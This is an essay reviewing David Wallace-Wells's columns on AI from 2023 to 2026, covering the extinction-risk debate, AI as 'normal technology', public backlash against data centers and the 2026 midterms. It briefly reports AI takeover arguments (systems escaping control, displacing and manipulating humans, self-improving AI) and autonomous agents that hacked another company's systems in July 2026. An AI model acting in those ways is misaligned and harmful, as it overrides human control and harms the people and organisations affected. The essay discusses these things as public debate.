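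The survey still has some value. The median for an extremely bad outcome had also been 5 percent in 2016. A repeat with 2,778 respondents produced a 5 percent figure too, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, an article about researchers' objections to the repeat. Katja Grace, who has led the surveys, argued in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underrate their methods. The results suggest that a typical researcher who answered thought catastrophe unlikely but possible, though the figures give only a rough idea of how unlikely. Carmona's summary mistakes a probability for a share of experts when it says that 10 percent of them believe AI will annihilate or displace humanity.

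The survey also fits the column's headline only loosely. AI Impacts chose respondents who had published at academic conferences, whether or not they worked at an AI lab. Altman's own statements gave Wallace-Wells better evidence of what the people running the labs believed.

### "Considerably more skeptical"

On 9 June 2023, Wallace-Wells talked about the column in Democracy Now!'s *How Artificial Intelligence Is Changing Us & Who Is Building It* (2023), an interview he shared with Anjan Sundaram, a journalist who had presented a television series on algorithms. He started by saying that, after recent hearings in Congress, he thought nobody had a workable definition of what they meant to regulate. AI could mean the software that matches Uber drivers with passengers, a program that suggests new drugs, ChatGPT, or some future machine that tries to outwit humanity. He was "considerably more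 skeptical" that such a machine was possible.

Wallace-Wells described the tools the public had seen so far as "a search engine that makes mistakes all the time." He saw no structural reason why the mistakes would stop, and he worried that such a tool might displace Wikipedia. His description of ChatGPT was reasonable in early 2023, though later models soon made it outdated. But it was a weak argument about existential risk even then, because the people who warned of extinction were talking about future systems, and he granted that the public tools were nothing like what would exist in 10 or 15 years.

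The harms he wanted people to discuss instead included bias and discrimination, and the damage to politics from disinformation and from bots that pass as human. He said researchers had warned about these for years but had never had the audience that talk of extinction attracted. When the hosts asked him about a headset Sundaram had tried in a Chinese factory, which tracked workers' brainwaves, Wallace-Wells objected to treating such surveillance as peculiar to China. He believed that some American trucking companies used cameras to follow drivers' eyes, though he admitted that the details were beyond his "pay grade". He compared this to Amazon's monitoring of its warehouse staff.

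Wallace-Wells then argued that technology executives preferred to tell Congress about an AI seizing the nuclear arsenal, which was "almost too abstract to regulate", because it drew attention away from inequality and prejudice, which lawmakers could do something about. He called this "a little bit of a bait and switch", and used the same phrase for the claim, which he associated with Eric Schmidt, that AI would solve climate change. He said the world already had the tools to eliminate perhaps 70 to 80 percent of its carbon emissions and lacked only the will to use them. In both cases, people could use an imagined future machine as an excuse to avoid a present decision. He wanted people to treat AI, like climate change, "in political terms rather than technological terms".

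The climate half of this is stronger. It agrees with "Beyond Catastrophe", where cheap solar power had already done much of the engineers' work. The accusation against the executives is harder to sustain. Altman had told Congress that he favoured government licences for the makers of the largest models, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. A licensing rule is neither abstract nor obviously a distraction, although an established company might want one to keep out competitors. Sundaram, who sat in on the same interview and had nothing to gain from OpenAI's success, called the fears of extinction "real and very well founded".

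### The researchers with nothing to sell

Ten days before the interview, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had released a 22-word statement signed by more than 350 people. They held that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to CJR, the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, kept the text short because a long list of proposals would dilute the message and the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat looked like or how to stop it.

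Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both signed, which was consistent with the suspicion that the statement was a marketing exercise. But the two most eminent signatories were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research made modern AI possible. Hinton had just left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers, and Bengio was a professor at the University of Montreal. Wallace-Wells had said, correctly, that many of the people most serious about AI did not share the existential worries, but executives' interests cannot explain why Hinton and Bengio did.

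Bengio did not use extinction to change the subject either. In an interview with Fortune (2023) that May, he called both the short-term and long-term dangers "very serious" and wanted governments to deal with them. He was hardly protecting the industry, since he thought, as Lovely reports in *Can Humanity Survive AI*, that it should be a crime to try to build AI systems that could overpower people and were designed to pursue their own interests. The open letter of March 2023, which asked for a six-month pause in developing the largest models, had more than 1,000 signatures, but few came from the leading labs. If extinction talk was mainly a lab tactic, it is odd that the labs held back from a proposal that would have slowed their own work.

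The 22-word statement was too short to give reasons, but *Facing ai extinction*, a comment article in New Scientist in April 2023, gave some. It argued that humans drove many species extinct by being better at competing for resources, without any particular malice, and that more capable AI systems could do the same to humans. They might displace people economically, and then politically through their skill at manipulation. The article also addressed the objection that AI is a tool and its owners would stay in charge. It argued that many people would switch on a system with a 99 percent chance of making them phenomenally rich and powerful, even if it had a 1 percent chance of escaping their control.

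Wallace-Wells did not answer this argument in the interview. He found the scenario implausible and speculated that it came from the science fiction executives had read as children. A few weeks later, Morozov (2023) made a fuller case for a similar position in *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence*. He described an ideology whose believers see ever more general AI as inevitable and, once safe, as good for everyone, and he thought the real risks lay in its politics. But if the 99-to-1 gamble is a fair picture, it is a political problem too, since one owner collects the winnings while everybody shares the risk.

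## His columns on AI from 2024 to 2026

By the summer of 2024, Wallace-Wells was describing the fear of extinction as past. "Remember the season of A.I. doom?" he asked at the start of a Times column that July, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted as *How long will AI's 'slop' era last?* Financial analysts now doubted that AI would earn back its cost. One at Barclays warned that investment might be three times as large as the expected returns. Another, writing for the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, put the shortfall at several hundred billion dollars a year. Goldman Sachs's head of equity research expected AI infrastructure to cost $1 trillion over several years, and asked what "$1 trillion problem" AI would solve.

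### AI slop and useful tools, July 2024

Wallace-Wells asked what AI was for, and wrote that "garbage" was an increasingly intuitive answer. He used the term "AI slop" for low-quality, often inaccurate text and images mass-produced by AI. Google's new AI summaries had advised people to eat at least one rock a day and to thicken pizza sauce with glue. One credited President Andrew Johnson, who died in 1875, with 13 college degrees earned between 1947 and 2012. Google's chief executive had admitted that "hallucinations", the false statements chatbots present as fact, are "inherent" to the technology. Wallace-Wells acknowledged that the answers might be reliable most of the time, but thought Google had given up some of the trustworthiness that made its search engine so important.

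He contrasted chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude with machine-learning tools trained for a narrow job. KoBold Metals had just announced the largest copper discovery in a decade, using AI that combined century-old mining reports with radar imagery and data on subatomic particles underground. AI had cut the time for some decisions on the electricity grid from ten minutes to one, and he wrote that it might eventually make the grid 40 percent more efficient. DeepMind's software could predict the shapes of proteins, a problem that had long held up biomedical research. The protein work was an established success and the 40 percent only an estimate of what might be possible, but together the examples support his point that the tools people feared least were, for the time being, the most useful.

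### "A.I. May Be Just Kind of Ordinary", August 2025

The column of 20 August 2025 starts from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had published with the Knight First Amendment Institute that April. They call AI normal because they see it as a tool people can keep control of, with effects that spread gradually, as electricity's did. They criticize utopians and doomsayers alike for treating AI as if it were a separate species. They also divide technological change into invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new work, gives an example from legal work. A better language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses the model is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor count most recent progress in AI as invention,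 so they expect its effects on society to take much longer.

Wallace-Wells thought this was becoming conventional wisdom. The AI text everyone had discussed in 2024 was "Situational Awareness", in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that superintelligence would arrive soon. A year later Aschenbrenner was running a $1.5 billion hedge fund. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had pointed out that each improvement in language models needed far more resources than the one before. OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed reviewers. Sam Altman acknowledged that AI was in a bubble, and he no longer found the term "artificial general intelligence" very useful. It is the usual name for AI that can match people at all kinds of tasks. Eric Schmidt wanted Silicon Valley to stop obsessing over artificial general intelligence and find practical uses for the tools it had.

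Much of this is evidence about mood. In 2023 Wallace-Wells had accused technology executives of talking about extinction to distract Congress, and now he cited some of the same people when they talked AI down. If self-interest explained their alarm, it could also explain their modesty. The reviews of GPT-5 were weak evidence too. Three weeks after the column, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warned, without naming him, that readers who had come to their view out of disappointment with GPT-5 might not have understood it. Their thesis is about how slowly people and institutions change, so a single product, weak or strong, is little evidence for or against it.

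Wallace-Wells acknowledged that a "normal" technology could still be enormous. A third of Americans reportedly used AI every day, and construction spending on data centers would probably soon exceed spending on offices. He wrote that AI might be normal because it was "not superhuman", did not copy itself and had not escaped human control. Or it might be normal like electricity and the internet, which people take for granted although they transformed the world. He concluded that the past year was perhaps reassuring about killer machines but should not make anyone confident about what was coming next.

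### "A.I. Populism Is Here. And No One Is Ready.", May 2026

In "A.I. Populism Is Here. And No One Is Ready.", which the Times published on 8 May 2026, Wallace-Wells argued that the founders of the AI labs had worried about machines and overlooked the public. AI populism is the public's political anger at AI and at the few companies and people who control it. He described an attempt to take over much of American life with tools from five companies run by five men, most of whom readers might know by their first names. Alex Beauchamp of Food and Water Watch, an environmental group, soon made the same observation, telling Spotlight PA (2026) that nobody could name the head of Exxon Mobil but many people saw the technology chiefs as "real, actual villains".

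Wallace-Wells also returned to a 2017 essay he had quoted in "The Church of Technology", in which Ted Chiang argued that Silicon Valley was unwittingly describing itself when it expressed fear of a ruthless AI. By 2026 a large part of the public held a similar opinion of the companies, and Wallace-Wells wrote that the labs now looked to many like "the new faces of American oligarchy".

His main evidence was polling by Heatmap, a news site that covers energy and climate. In September 2025, voters supported a new data center in their community by a margin of 2 points. By February 2026, they opposed one by 24 points. The poll measures anger at the labs only indirectly, since a person may object to a data center's noise or water use and have no opinion of Altman. Wallace-Wells linked opposition to data centers with anger at the labs through the economy, noting that the country was short of perhaps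 10 million homes but had spent more on AI infrastructure in 2025 than on single-family houses.

He thought diffusion might limit the labs' power. New models run into what he called "human bottlenecks and real-world obstacles", and the people who find uses for them may not work at a lab. AI could then keep improving quickly and change much of life without all the power ending up with five men. This depends on who owns the technology as it spreads. If every business rents its AI from the same five companies, diffusion makes those companies stronger. Wallace-Wells's forecast of an open equivalent of Anthropic's Claude Mythos within six months matters here because anyone can download an open model and run it without paying the lab that first reached that level.

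### "I Expected Tech Fatalism", August 2026

Opposition to data centers kept growing after the May column. *The Backlash to the Boom* (Meyer, 2026) reported that 70 percent of Americans opposed a local data center in Heatmap's late-May poll. Gallup found almost the same that month, with 71 percent opposed and 48 percent strongly opposed, according to The New Republic. Opposition to nuclear power plants had never gone above 63 percent in Gallup's long-running survey. In July, Wallace-Wells and Meyer asked in the Times, "Is This the Fastest Opinion Shift in American Politics?" The gap in Heatmap's polling had reached about 50 points.

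The next month Wallace-Wells published "I Expected Tech Fatalism. Americans Are Putting Up a Remarkable Fight Instead." He had been fatalistic himself, and had once called the movement against data centers "a pretty quixotic way of fighting the ...". In The Nation's *The Amazing Movement Against Data Centers, plus How to Be a Dissident* (2026), a podcast interview released on 9 September, he told the host Jon Wiener that he felt "shamed" by what had happened since. He had seen the hostile polls months earlier, but had assumed that citizens rarely control the forces that shape their lives, and that people would express their disgust and the corporations would win.

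By September, some 500 local jurisdictions had passed moratoriums, and New York had become the first state to adopt one. The Democratic governor of Pennsylvania and the Republican governor of Texas had issued executive orders to similar effect. In the column, Wallace-Wells described an alliance of climate activists, "MAHA moms" (followers of the Make America Healthy Again movement) and "plenty of normies", in a passage that NextDraft's *Left, Right, and (Data) Center* quotes. He was most impressed that communities were turning down money. Loudoun County in Virginia, the richest county in the country, expected data centers to supply more than half of its tax revenue within a few years, and elementary school teachers in Richland Parish, Louisiana, had received $50,000 bonuses because of one project. He admitted some ambivalence because he thought the benefits to poor areas could be significant.

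Wallace-Wells argued that opposition to data centers was more than the usual reluctance to live beside a building site. By his figures, 75 percent of Americans opposed a data center in their own community and 55 percent favored a national moratorium, while more than two-thirds would accept a solar farm. The comparison with solar power is persuasive, but he went too far when he took the 55 percent to mean that most Americans want no data centers at all. A moratorium is a pause, and some of its supporters may want to build later on better terms.

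He doubted that the movement would do much to slow AI, because construction was still accelerating, companies moved cancelled projects to friendlier places, and they could do much of the work abroad. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) reported in October that public opposition had stalled or blocked projects worth more than $100 billion, which suggests that the movement was at least costly to the companies. *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, is harsher. It argues that the companies can tolerate losing a significant fraction of their proposals, and that fighting over buildings distracts opponents from the larger prize the companies are after. Wallace-Wells, who admired the movement, had made the same complaint about talk of extinction.

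### Errors and proofs

Wallace-Wells said in 2023 that he saw no structural reason why chatbots would stop making mistakes, and they still make them. In February 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor published a paper with a colleague on the "capability-reliability gap", their term for the distance between what AI agents can do and what they do dependably. But Wallace-Wells had also expected the errors to limit what the technology was good for, and for some kinds of work they no longer do. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) recounts how he obtained it by patiently prompting an unreleased Claude model, whose explanation ran to more than 250,000 pages. Readers don't have to rely on that explanation,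 because the proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and the Lean community verified it.

The proof also overturns the contrast he drew in 2024, when he placed Claude among the chatbots that produced slop and credited the scientific successes to narrow tools. On 6 October, about six weeks before Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem in mathematics.

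The results of 2026 challenge one of the two meanings he gave "ordinary" AI more than the other. A system that proves what no mathematician could prove is superhuman in at least one field. Control over AI also looks less secure, since in July 2026 swarms of autonomous agents made by OpenAI hacked into another company's systems. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) lists that episode among the causes of public anxiety. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have said the time to panic was when AI agents conspired to hack websites and AI solved the great mathematical problems. He complains of a "shell game" in which sceptics dismiss each result and ask to be woken for the next one. The results are much weaker evidence against the other meaning, the comparison with electricity, because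 electricity also did things no person could do and factories still took decades to reorganise around it.

Narayanan and Kapoor defend that second sense. Three days after OpenAI's manuscripts appeared, Narayanan made the case to Wallace-Wells's Times colleague Ezra Klein in The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). The pair's latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), came out on 10 November, written with Rishi Bommasani to launch a research organisation. The three call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast the transformation happens. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials take years. They criticise people who stop at that observation, and want to find out how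 to make the trials faster.

They also see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the pessimists in Wallace-Wells's first AI column, drew the opposite conclusion ten days later. In a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he argued that the methods behind the proof should work for anything one can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. The disagreement is now largely about whether AI research is more like mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, or more like the work those reviewers rejected. If Yudkowsky is right about that, Wallace-Wells's 2025 column will prove wrong in both senses of "normal".

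His forecast about Claude Mythos is harder to judge, because no agreed test says when an open model is equivalent to a closed one. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which agrees with the direction of his forecast, but they don't address the six-month figure.

Critics have rarely responded to the AI columns by name, and nobody appears to have checked them the way the sixteen scientists checked his climate essay. The novelist Arnon Grunberg quoted the 2025 column at length in *Safety*, on his website, and picked out the phrase "charismatic megatraumas", Wallace-Wells's term for nuclear weapons, climate change, pandemics and AI.

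### Extinction returns to the news

In May 2026 Wallace-Wells remarked, correctly at the time, that people were hearing less about near-term existential risk. In March the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) had described a public that "moved on" and used AI to plan children's birthday parties.

The lull ended four months after his column, on 9 September, when Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither it nor OpenAI, where he had also worked, was acting responsibly. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduced his post the following week, when it had 169 million views. The political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that anyone could reach such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job", though Coxon had done three years of research at the two companies. Hall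 reported in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that a colleague still at Anthropic shared Coxon's fears, while security experts thought the incidents on record called for tighter oversight rather than panic.

Some sceptics replied much as Wallace-Wells had in 2023. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story that the AI industry had imposed, and Barrett told readers to treat the executives' apocalyptic talk as misdirection. This criticism may be fair when applied to executives who warn of disaster and carry on building AI, but it is harder to apply to a researcher who gave up his job.

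Wallace-Wells had treated the fear of extinction and the politics of AI as competitors for attention, but voters raised both. At a meeting with a congresswoman in suburban New Jersey that September, Barrett heard his neighbours ask about the resources data centers consume and about self-improving machines taking over the world. Wallace-Wells's latest known discussion of AI, a conversation with The Nation, came out on the day Coxon resigned, so he has yet to comment on the resignation or the mathematics that followed.

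### AI populism at the polls

When Wiener asked about the Senate race in Ohio, where the Democrat Sherrod Brown was calling his opponent "the face of data centers", Wallace-Wells answered that data centers alone would not decide any race. But he expected politicians who had promoted them to suffer for it. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Heatmap concluded that data centers were "the new political punching bag". The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, counted AI as a newly prominent issue on which candidates of both parties had campaigned. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, was more cautious. Its *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, although the industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favour AI safety did well. Wallace-Wells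 was right that the anger was real and crossed party lines, but in most of the country it had not yet become a reason to vote for one candidate over another.
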